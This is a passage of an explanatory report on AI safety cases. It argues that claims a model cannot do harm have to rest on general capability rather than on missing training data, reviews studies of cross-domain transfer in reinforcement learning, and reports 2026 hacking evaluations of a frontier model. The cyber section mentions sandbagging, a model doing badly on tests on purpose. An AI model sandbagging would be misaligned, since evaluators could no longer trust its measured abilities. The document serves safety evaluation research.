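# Why a claim that an AI model cannot do something must rest on its general capability, not on what its training data left out

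## What an inability argument claims, and how training data gets into it

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. When a model does badly on these tests, the company can argue that it is safe to release because the model could not cause that damage even if someone removed every safeguard and tried to make it do so. This is called an inability argument, and it is the simplest reassurance a developer can give.

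An old test result about biology may not hold after the company changes the model. Repeating every test after every round of training is expensive, so the company may be tempted to rely on the old result if the new training had nothing to do with biology. Whether it can do so depends on how models acquire their abilities.

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous, mostly unsorted collection, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer shapes the model with narrower material, either by fine-tuning it on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that, since late 2024, reasoning models and machine-made training data have made post-training costly and increasingly important.

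### The parts of a safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long set out this sort of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the format in 1965, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its spread to cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, applied it to the most advanced AI models. On their account, a safety case has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and the system counts as unsafe until the reviewer accepts the argument that it is safe. One objective they sketch is a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.

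Many AI safety cases use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot do X". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or an expert's written opinion. In this notation, an argument is the rule that gets you from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge. A defeater is a stated reason why the claim might not follow from the evidence. Safety case writers are supposed to include the defeaters so that a reviewer can see where the case might fail.

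A substitution argument replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable claim about something similar. For example, "the model is bad at finding security holes" becomes "the model failed this set of security exercises". The argument is only as strong as the assumption that performance on the exercises reflects the ability to find security holes. In the notation, this assumption goes in a separate box called a side-claim.

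### The six premises

The usual version of the inability argument comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, who sort the reasons for trusting an AI system into inability, control (restrictions stop it from doing harm), trustworthiness (it could do harm but won't) and deference (a credible AI adviser vouches for it). They compare the system to a robber who fails to steal a diamond. Under inability, the robber is an infant. The claim is a strong one, since the system has to be incapable in any setting it could realistically end up in, including one where somebody has published the model for anyone to download and alter. Six premises carry it:

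1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, has worked out how users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing held them back.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks. These are tasks that people can safely test, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the attackers' strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
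5. The system will go on failing them as it learns, or as people modify it, during the period of use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the system itself.

Developers use proxy tasks because nobody can safely test whether a model will help build a bioweapon. They can test whether it gets more than half the answers right on a set of questions about bioweapon development, to take one of Clymer and colleagues' examples. They fine-tune the model because a low score could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Trying to draw out an ability, through prompting, tools, computing budget or further training, is called elicitation. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations was the gold standard in 2024, but it can miss an ability if the model would do the task in a way the demonstrations don't show. And no red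 team will find the best scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, a measured distance between what the model can do and what would be dangerous.

Unlike the other premises, premise 5 is a forecast, so it can fail even if the tests are flawless. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that learns from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and pieces together steps it did not know before. They also imagine someone training a published model on data that brings out new abilities. The example of the professors involves learning from the dangerous domain itself (a domain is a field of hazardous ability about which a safety case makes a claim). The paper's remedies are to keep testing after release, or to forecast the model's abilities from the amount of computing used in training and show a comfortable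 margin. These remedies don't depend on the domain, so they aren't limited to cases where the model learns from the dangerous one.

In an appendix, the same paper considers erasing dangerous facts from a model's knowledge, either by filtering the training data or by later "unlearning", and rates the most that this can contribute as weak to moderate. Many ways of getting round a developer's controls, such as persuading a person to help, don't require any particular facts.

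### One branch of the cyber template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, applied this outline to hacking and diagrammed the full argument. The top claim is that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They split this risk into conventional and novel attacks, and leave the novel ones largely to monitoring after release, since it is hard to test for an attack nobody has thought of. They divide conventional attacks into risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer has to examine at least the easiest of these, on the reasoning that a model too weak for the easy ones is unlikely to be much use for the rest.

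In the branch worked through in detail, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. This person tries to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. The claim is that the model cannot raise them to the level of the next attacker up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience.

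Evaluators won't test that on a working power grid, so the template substitutes two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. In each exercise, the player searches a practice system for a hidden string of characters, the flag. Grading is easy because the player either finds the flag or doesn't, but the pass mark is harder to set correctly. Evaluators need to know how a non-expert and an apprentice would each score with only an internet search to help them, ideally from experiments with real people. The side-claim is that a model scoring below the mark is not a concern under this risk model. This claim has two defeaters: evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model is bad at, and adding up separate scores may miss what the model can do by combining skills.

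The last step is to test the model on the exercises. The developer might run the test automatically, with a human overseer giving hints, and then report as evidence that the model scored below the apprentice's mark. A reviewer will want to know whether the testers tried hard enough and whether the model was sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). A government that owns a private database of vulnerabilities, and can fine-tune a model on it, may outdo even diligent testers. The template addresses that defeater by setting conservative thresholds.

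Nothing in this chain concerns what the developer trained the model on. The evidence about the model's ability is performance all the way down. Nor is the chain peculiar to formal documents: according to the AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making this argument implicitly. (The institute, a British government body, helped to write the template.)

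The template has a protocol for revising the case when the context changes, for example when new threats appear, but it has a weakness: it doesn't spell out a separate step for when the developer retrains the model. Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, while in other industries a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is taken out of service. Lee and colleagues add that many organisations build on models that someone else updates without notice, so the system in use may not be the one that passed the tests.

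### The data-absence argument

Suppose a company tests a model, finds that it cannot help anyone make a bioweapon, and six months later gives it another round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Someone then has to judge whether premise 5 held. The quick answer is that the company added only mathematics and code, so the biology claim stands. The full argument is as follows.

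1. Before the update, tests showed that the model lacked the ability to cause harm in the domain.
2. The post-training data in the update contained nothing about the domain.
3. **Hidden premise:** a model gains ability in a domain only by training on that domain.
4. So the update gave the model no new ability in the domain (from 2 and 3).
5. So the updated model still lacks the ability to cause harm there (from 1 and 4).

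If the first three lines are true, the conclusion follows. An auditor can check lines 1 and 2 against test reports and data inventories, but line 3 goes unstated, and the argument depends mainly on it. In the notation of a safety case, the developer has substituted a claim about data for a claim about ability and left the side-claim's box empty.

Training on a domain tends to raise a model's ability in that domain, sometimes enormously. Goemans and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, cite earlier research in which specialised data sets helped as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute. This finding makes line 3 tempting, but the hidden premise is that an update with no material from a domain leaves the model's ability in that domain unchanged. That is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

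A model that has read a large part of the web has read a good deal of biology. If training on mathematics makes it better at long chains of reasoning, or at noticing its own mistakes, it may also use that biology better. Researchers call a gain in one domain caused by training in another "transfer", and in a safety case, transfer is the defeater for line 3. Experiments are needed to show how large the transfer is and between which domains it occurs.

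A cruder version of the argument drops line 1 and goes straight from "the domain was not in the post-training data" to "the model lacks the ability". That version fails even if line 3 is true, unless the domain was also missing from the pretraining data.

### How close published documents come

No published safety case seems to use the data-absence argument openly, so the five lines above are a reconstruction. The closest things to it are in system cards, the documents companies publish about how a new model was tested.

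Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates dangerous abilities by level, and a model that reaches "High" needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* rates o3 below High in all three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2025 the company moved Operator, an agent that works a web browser, onto a variant of o3. In the addendum on o3 Operator, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the variant "inherits" all three ratings, noting that it had minimal additional training, including safety data on when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation, and no direct access to a coding environment. OpenAI ran its biology tests on the variant, which did worse than o3, but the addendum reports no new tests for the other two categories. This reasoning relies at least as much on how little additional training the variant had as on what that training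 covered, so it is similar to the data-absence argument but not a pure example of it.

A week earlier OpenAI had released codex-1, a version of o3 for software engineering. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) first describes the added training data as emphasising human-like coding style and safety, without much effect on the model's dangerous abilities. It then supports this with similar scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Four months later OpenAI released the successor, GPT-5-Codex, with almost the same sentence about coding style. Yet OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) records significant improvement on capture-the-flag exercises and simulated networks, though not enough to reach High in cybersecurity. Some of the gain may come from the newer model underlying GPT-5-Codex, but a reader could not have predicted it from the description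 of the data alone.

Google DeepMind has argued instead from overall ability, using its tests of Gemini 3 Pro to clear Gemini 3 Flash because Flash is the less capable of the two (*Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*). For a browser-using model, its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) says the assessment was skipped because people use the model through a restricted tool, which is closer to an argument from control than to one from inability. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a model with robotics data added to the Gemini 3.5 training sets, mentions no such assessment and gives no reason for leaving it out, so it would be unfair to attribute the data-absence argument to that card.

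### What makes the claim expire

These cases differ in what would have to change before the developer gave up the claim. Indexing a claim means naming the variable it depends on, as a food label ties "safe to eat" to a date. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training using up to 10% of the pretraining compute. Once the model has passed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

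The data-absence argument rests the claim that a model cannot do a biology task on the lack of biology in its post-training data. By that standard, the claim would no longer hold if school botany questions were added to the data, but it would survive training on mathematics and code, however much that training improved the model. If the claim rests instead on general capability, meaning what a model's scores on many unlike tests have in common, the botany questions hardly matter, and the claim stops holding once training on mathematics and code raises those scores far enough.

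General capabilities can also rise without further training. Goemans and colleagues (2026) list three sources of gains that don't require retraining the underlying model: more computing while it works on an answer, better scaffolding and tools, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. With one technique that uses more computing at answer time, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. An inventory of training data would not show any of these gains. A capability-raising update therefore has to mean any change to a model, its tools or its computing budget that can raise general capability.

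OpenAI's ratings show how quickly an inability claim can go out of date. When the company combined Operator's browser with a terminal and outside data sources, it treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that definitive evidence was lacking. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three new models as High in cybersecurity too, and AI self-improvement was the only tracked category still below the High threshold.

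The thesis is that an inability claim must rest on a model's general capability, not on the absence of a domain from its post-training data, and must expire when that capability rises. The thesis applies only to post-training, because if a developer filters a domain out of pretraining, the model may never learn the material.

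## How training in one domain raises ability in another

One clean counterexample would refute the hidden premise of the data-absence argument as a universal claim, but it would not settle much for a safety case. A gain of half a point in biology after a year of mathematics training, for example, would be harmless. The safety case depends on how large the gains are and whether anyone could have predicted them.

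Researchers study this by training an open model on one domain with reinforcement learning and testing it on others before and after. Most of the studies below use the same algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. A checker typically gives each answer a reward R, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets a score called its advantage:

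A = (R − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the algorithm can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally.

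The rewards also contain almost no facts. They show only whether an answer to a mathematics problem was right, and include nothing about cells or software vulnerabilities. If biology scores rise after this kind of training, the model's knowledge of biology must come from a source other than the rewards.

### Three routes, traced through one chemistry problem

*Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a chemistry problem that helps separate the possibilities. The task is to find the equilibrium pressure of nitric oxide when nitrosyl chloride gas breaks down into nitric oxide and chlorine at 600 kelvin. The equilibrium constant is 0.060, and the starting pressures are 675 torr of nitrosyl chloride, 43 torr of nitric oxide and 23 torr of chlorine.

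Solving the problem takes knowledge, reasoning and execution. The solver has to know the equation that links the equilibrium constant to the three pressures, and that the equation conventionally uses pressures in atmospheres. The solver then has to reason out which way the reaction will run, write all three pressures in terms of one unknown, and check the result. The execution step is solving a cubic equation, which a model with a code interpreter can do by writing a short program.

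The model in the example wrote tidy code and made the equation balance, but it made a knowledge error by leaving the pressures in torr instead of converting them to atmospheres. With the pressures in torr, the reaction seems to run backwards, and nitric oxide falls to about 37 torr. After conversion, the reaction runs forwards and the answer is about 265 torr.

Training on mathematics alone could have prevented this mistake in three ways:

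- **It could make stored knowledge usable.** General chemistry textbooks explain the convention, so a model that has read much of the web has very probably met it. Suppose the model applies it in one attempt out of ten. Training that rewards setting problems up carefully might raise that to eight out of ten. This improves the knowledge part without adding any knowledge.
- **It could build skills that the domains share**, such as planning, checking, persistence and tool use. A habit of asking whether the units agree, picked up on mathematics problems, would have caught the slip. This improves reasoning and execution.
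- **It could help the model make more of documents.** If a user pastes in the textbook page, a better reasoner is more likely to find the sentence about atmospheres and act on it. The missing knowledge then comes from the page, and the training improves the reasoning that puts it to use.

None of these would help with a fact that was missing from both the pretraining data and the documents supplied.

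### Ability that pretraining already stored

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence for the stored-knowledge route in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and no post-training, on 48,000 mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one try rose from 16% to 33%. But when allowed up to 1,024 tries, the model solved 90% of the problems before this training and 83% after it. Most of the ability that the training seemed to add was therefore already in the model, though it rarely showed in a single try.

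They also sorted the solutions to 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming by method. After training, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from 16 answers by the untrained model. That figure probably overstates the novelty, because a method that the untrained model uses one time in twenty has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

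If reinforcement learning mostly brings out stored ability, training on almost anything should help most in the domains that pretraining covered well. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found roughly that pattern in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one domain at a time, then tested them on all six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. Training on other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and tables barely improved unless the model trained on them.

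The researchers continued each training run until its scores levelled off, to rule out that the models had only learned to follow instructions. They attribute the results to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in pretraining data. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of that material the models had seen.

The gains were also uneven within a domain. Scores rose most on easier tests, such as MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. They rose much less on harder tests, such as AIME and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. This gives some support to the data-absence argument, because the abilities that worry safety evaluators tend to be difficult ones.

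In Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *When Domains Interact*, the same split shows up in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They gave it 5,000 problems from one of four domains and recorded how far each test score moved, in percentage points:

| Training domain | MATH500 | GPQA (science) | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
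| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems involve knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on these problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved its logic only a little compared with the 76.6 points from training on logic itself.

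Part of the gain in the science column may come from learning the answer format. GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing should get about 25%. The model started at between 8% and 11%, probably because it was failing to give answers in a form the grader could read.

Published biology and computer security are abundant on the web, as are science and code, while knights and knaves puzzles are not. If pretraining exposure is what matters, the hidden premise is weakest in the domains that safety cases address and strongest in niche puzzles. The exception would be the parts of a hazardous domain that people rarely write down, such as practical laboratory technique, where the model may have learned little in pretraining for later training to bring out.

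### Skills that domains share

*Reasoning Gym*, by Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), is a library of more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. Because the problems are new, a model can't do well by remembering them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games hardly improved its score on games but raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. Training in one category sometimes lowered scores in another. Algebra training, for example, reduced the score on ARC, a set of abstract grid puzzles, from 6.5% to 4.2%.

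These gains could still reflect ability stored during pretraining, which covers algebra thoroughly. That explanation is harder to apply to a result from Cheng, Huang and colleagues, who tested their mathematics-trained models on BoxNet, a puzzle about planning how to move boxes around a grid. Qwen's success rate on one try rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. For Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, the one-try rate fell slightly, but the 1,024-try rate rose from 16% to 30%. After training on mathematics alone, both models could solve problems that they had not solved in 1,024 tries before. The original models may already have had a very small chance of using the necessary methods, but a tester who relied on repeated sampling would have missed them.

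Tool use is the shared skill most obviously relevant to hazardous work. Chen and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 models to use a Python interpreter by training them only on mathematics problems, then tested them on GPQA and on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects. Giving the interpreter to the untrained 32-billion-parameter model lowered its GPQA score from 38.6% to 35.1% and its WebInstruct score from 68.5% to 61.9%. After training, the model with the interpreter scored 46.4% on GPQA and 82.3% on WebInstruct. They report that the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same trend in biology, physics, business and philosophy as in mathematics.

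The reward had one part for correct answers and another for well-formed tool calls. In an ablation, the researchers trained the larger model again without this two-part reward, and it scored 68.9% on WebInstruct, almost the same as the untrained model without the interpreter. So the gain that carried over seems to depend on the model learning to operate the tool properly. Training also led models to use the interpreter for more rounds, with the average rising from 1.6 to 4 when training started from a base model.

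### Documents put in front of the model

There is less evidence that mathematics training helps a model use supplied documents. CoQA tests this fairly directly, since the model must answer questions about a passage it is given. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, mathematics training raised Qwen's CoQA score from 11.8 to 53.6 and Gemma's from 52.3 to 78.6. These are each model's largest gains outside mathematics, but they are also the hardest to trust, because CoQA compares the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer. A model can therefore score far higher by answering more briefly, without understanding the passage any better. When the same researchers fine-tuned the models on worked solutions instead, both scores fell to 1.6. The models probably didn't lose the ability to read, so the fall looks like a change in how they answered.

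Questions about tables also test this, since the table comes with the question. Tables were among the domains that barely improved in Cheng, Hao and colleagues' six-domain study. On this evidence, the document route is a sensible hypothesis, but too uncertain to rely on heavily yet. A good test would use long technical documents and a grader that ignores the form of the answer.

### Where training elsewhere does nothing, or does harm

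Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about transfer. They first compared 18 published models with the versions they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks. Models trained only on code gained an average of 15.44 points on mathematics, more than the 9.49 they gained on code. But models trained on mathematics, code or both lost an average of 0.27 points on tests that require knowledge of medicine, law or finance.

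Individual models varied widely around these averages. Two of the five code-only models gained 25 and 30 points on code, while two others got worse. The developers had also used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain: mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy questions. Mathematics training helped with code more than code training helped with mathematics. The mathematics and code models both did worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. None of the three models gained significantly on average across the domains it had not trained on. Mathematics training raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered scores in the other domains by 1.8. When the researchers repeated the mathematics run on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, scores in the other domains rose by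 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

The knowledge-heavy tests are closest to a biology claim, so this result supports the data-absence argument more than any other in these studies. We would also expect it from the three routes, since these questions depend mainly on whether the model knows a fact.

Mathematics training can also worsen coding performance. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on two kinds of mathematics. With Countdown, a game of combining numbers to hit a target, the model's average coding score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. With competition-style problems, the average fell to 60.6%, with HumanEval rising from 70.1% to 82.0% and MBPP falling from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both benchmarks test short Python programs, so a change in coding ability alone is hard to reconcile with these opposite results. The researchers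 put worked examples before the MBPP questions but not the HumanEval ones, so the model may have struggled with the layout.

Other pairings in the same study raised scores. For example, training on knights and knaves puzzles raised the MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that mathematics training on two smaller Qwen models left HumanEval scores the same or slightly better, so mathematics training doesn't always harm coding.

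Agents, which act over many steps, did even worse. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each in one of four text environments: an online shop, a household, a science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Before this training, they warmed the model up on examples from three of the four. They tested each trained model in the other three environments, and all twelve scores fell. For example, household training raised the household score by 60.6 points but cut the laboratory score from 18% to 10%.

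Similarity between environments did not predict how far performance fell. The laboratory tasks are a harder version of the household tasks, yet training on Sokoban preserved more laboratory skill than training on the household tasks did. Liu and colleagues found that training environments preserved skills in other environments better when they required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to sort through. Their study covered only four environments, so they call this evidence indicative.

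They then tested part of the idea by adding irrelevant text to what the model saw in training, such as a remark that a wall was blue. Shop training without this text had cut the household score from 21.9% to 17.0%, but shop training with it raised the score to 25.8%.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement comes from the starting models. Yang and colleagues saw MATH500 rise by about 20 points whichever domain they trained on, but they began with a model that had no post-training and plenty of stored ability to bring out. Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less left to bring out. Yang and colleagues also show more directly that the starting point matters. Mathematics training raised the original model's GPQA score by 9 points, but it cut the score from 38.3%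 to 25.4% when the model had first been trained on science.

The mathematics runs by Cheng, Huang and colleagues make a similar point. They gave Qwen and Gemma the same problems and the same training recipe, and scores outside mathematics often moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base, before → after | Gemma-3-12B-IT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
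| GPQA (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| HEAD-QA (healthcare exams) | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |

Qwen was a base model and Gemma had already been post-trained, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of earlier post-training. Scores on healthcare exams hardly changed for either model, which fits Hu and colleagues' result on knowledge-heavy tests. However, the grader took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without letting the model reason first.

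Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory that covers both gains and losses. They treat answering as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out, and ask what training on one problem does to the choice of strategy on another. In the simplest case, the answer is:

change in log-odds on the new problem = c × change in log-odds on the training problem

The odds are the model's odds of choosing a strategy that works on the training problem, and c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation. Suppose training multiplies those odds by nine and c is 0.5. The odds on the new problem then triple, because the square root of nine is three. If the model used a strategy 10% of the time on the new problem before training (odds of 1 to 9), it uses it 25% of the time afterward (odds of 1 to 3).

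The score goes up if that strategy also works on the new problem, and goes down if it doesn't, because the model has become more likely to choose a bad approach. For example, writing out every step suits an algebra problem but may ruin an answer that has to follow a strict layout. The theory explains this pattern better than it predicts any particular score, because it makes the large simplification that the model's internal representation stays fixed during training. It still suggests why subject labels are a poor guide, since the overlap depends on how the model represents the two problems, and an auditor can't learn that from a list of training topics.

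Answer format probably explains many of the largest gains and losses. When Li and colleagues trained their base model on code, its MATH500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. They attributed the losses outside coding partly to rigid output that the grader could not parse. The version already trained to follow instructions rose from 69% to 72% on MATH500 after training on the same data. A safety case cannot rely on a loss of this kind, because a user can often fix bad formatting with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning, and a claim of inability has to hold even then.

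The effect on other domains also depends on the training method. The studies so far used reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on worked solutions tends to do more damage outside the training domain. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning cut Gemma's LiveCodeBench score from 30.5% to 8.9%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than fine-tuning does, though the gains outside mathematics were limited.

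### What small open models can show about frontier ones

A model can improve in one domain by training in another. Models improved at algebra after training on algorithms, at box-moving puzzles after training on mathematics, and at questions from many subjects after learning to use a tool on mathematics. Some of these gains were large, and formatting is unlikely to explain all of them.

A defender of the data-absence argument can still fairly reply that an inability argument should rest on scores after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks, not on plain test scores. If the testers did this fine-tuning properly before the update, their scores already include the model's stored ability, so later mathematics training can't raise them by bringing that ability out. The claim therefore depends on whether training elsewhere raises the level the model reaches after fine-tuning on the domain itself.

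Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They trained the model on one domain and then on a target domain, and compared the result with training on the target alone. Mathematics followed by science scored 40.8% on GPQA, against 38.3% for science alone. Across all twelve pairings, the earlier training changed the final score by between −7.6 and +2.5 points, far less than the gains in plain scores. These results come from one small model with 5,000 problems per domain, but they suggest that good elicitation removes much of the transfer problem for a modest update. The BoxNet result suggests the opposite, but it used repeated sampling, a weaker form of elicitation than fine-tuning. The evidence against the premise is therefore strong for plain scores and thin for fully elicited ability. Most claims will fall between the two, because testers rarely bring out everything a model can do.

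These experiments leave the size of the effect in a frontier model uncertain. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, and the controlled runs used a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of problems, mostly from one domain. Frontier developers train much larger models on many domains at once. A larger model has more stored knowledge for training to draw on, which should increase transfer. But it has usually had a lot of post-training already, which should leave less to gain.

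The evidence is mixed on whether transfer between domains grows with model size. Cheng, Hao and colleagues saw much the same pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In Chen and colleagues' tool-use study, the smaller model gained 3.2 points on GPQA and the larger gained 7.8. Hu and colleagues compared published models of different sizes and found that gains in the training domain grew faster with size than gains elsewhere.

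So figures like +25 points or −0.27 points can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model. These experiments also don't test hazardous abilities directly. They use multiple-choice biology questions and short Python functions, which are very different from planning laboratory work or breaking into a network. Evidence about those abilities has to come from frontier models, and the 2026 results in hacking and protein design are the closest to it so far. A developer could also run Yang and colleagues' comparison on its own systems by fine-tuning the old model and the updated one on the same biology data and checking whether the updated one performs better.

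## Two cases from 2026: hacking and protein design

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public. The model was so good at breaking into software that Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, which they call "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

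Taken at face value, this means the unstated premise of the data-absence argument was false for a frontier model, in a domain that safety cases cover. The strength of this evidence depends on how large the gain was and whether Anthropic's explanation is right.

### How large the gain was

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic compared the two models on three tests:

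- CyberGym gives the model descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities and asks it to crash the affected programs.
- The Firefox test asks the model to turn flaws in one version of the browser, all fixed in the next version, into working exploits.
- The open-source test gives the model one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand projects. Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-step scale, and the top step is complete control of the program.

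The British government's AI Security Institute ran a fourth test, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, score | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |
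| Open-source projects, programs fully controlled | 0 | 10 |
| Simulated network, average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Simulated network, complete takeovers in 10 tries | 0 | 3 |

Opus 4.6 needed several hundred attempts to produce its two Firefox exploits. The CyberGym gap looks modest by comparison, partly because the test leaves little room for higher scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, treats CyberGym as nearly saturated. It also gives Opus 4.6 a score of 74%, from a later Anthropic system card, which would narrow the gap further.

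Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These engineers resemble the "technical non-expert" in the cyber safety case template, though people who work at an AI company probably know more about software than the data analyst its writers had in mind.

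The institute's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The last two rows of the table come from the same runs. The average number of steps rose by about a third, while complete takeovers rose from none to three. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so a moderate gain in reliability can make the success rate jump. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 75% of the time will complete about one attack in 300, while a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete more than one in three. A developer who watched only the completed attacks would see almost none and then a sudden rise, even if the underlying skill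 had improved steadily.

The institute first tested an early version of the model. It later tested the version that Anthropic's partners received in April, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 tries. With only ten tries, two equally good versions would differ by that much by chance more than one time in ten. But the April version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 tries, and the early version never completed it. Epoch AI also rates the April version as much stronger across its tests. People who found the early version about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were right about that version. If a safety case named only "Mythos Preview", readers couldn't tell which of the two versions it meant.

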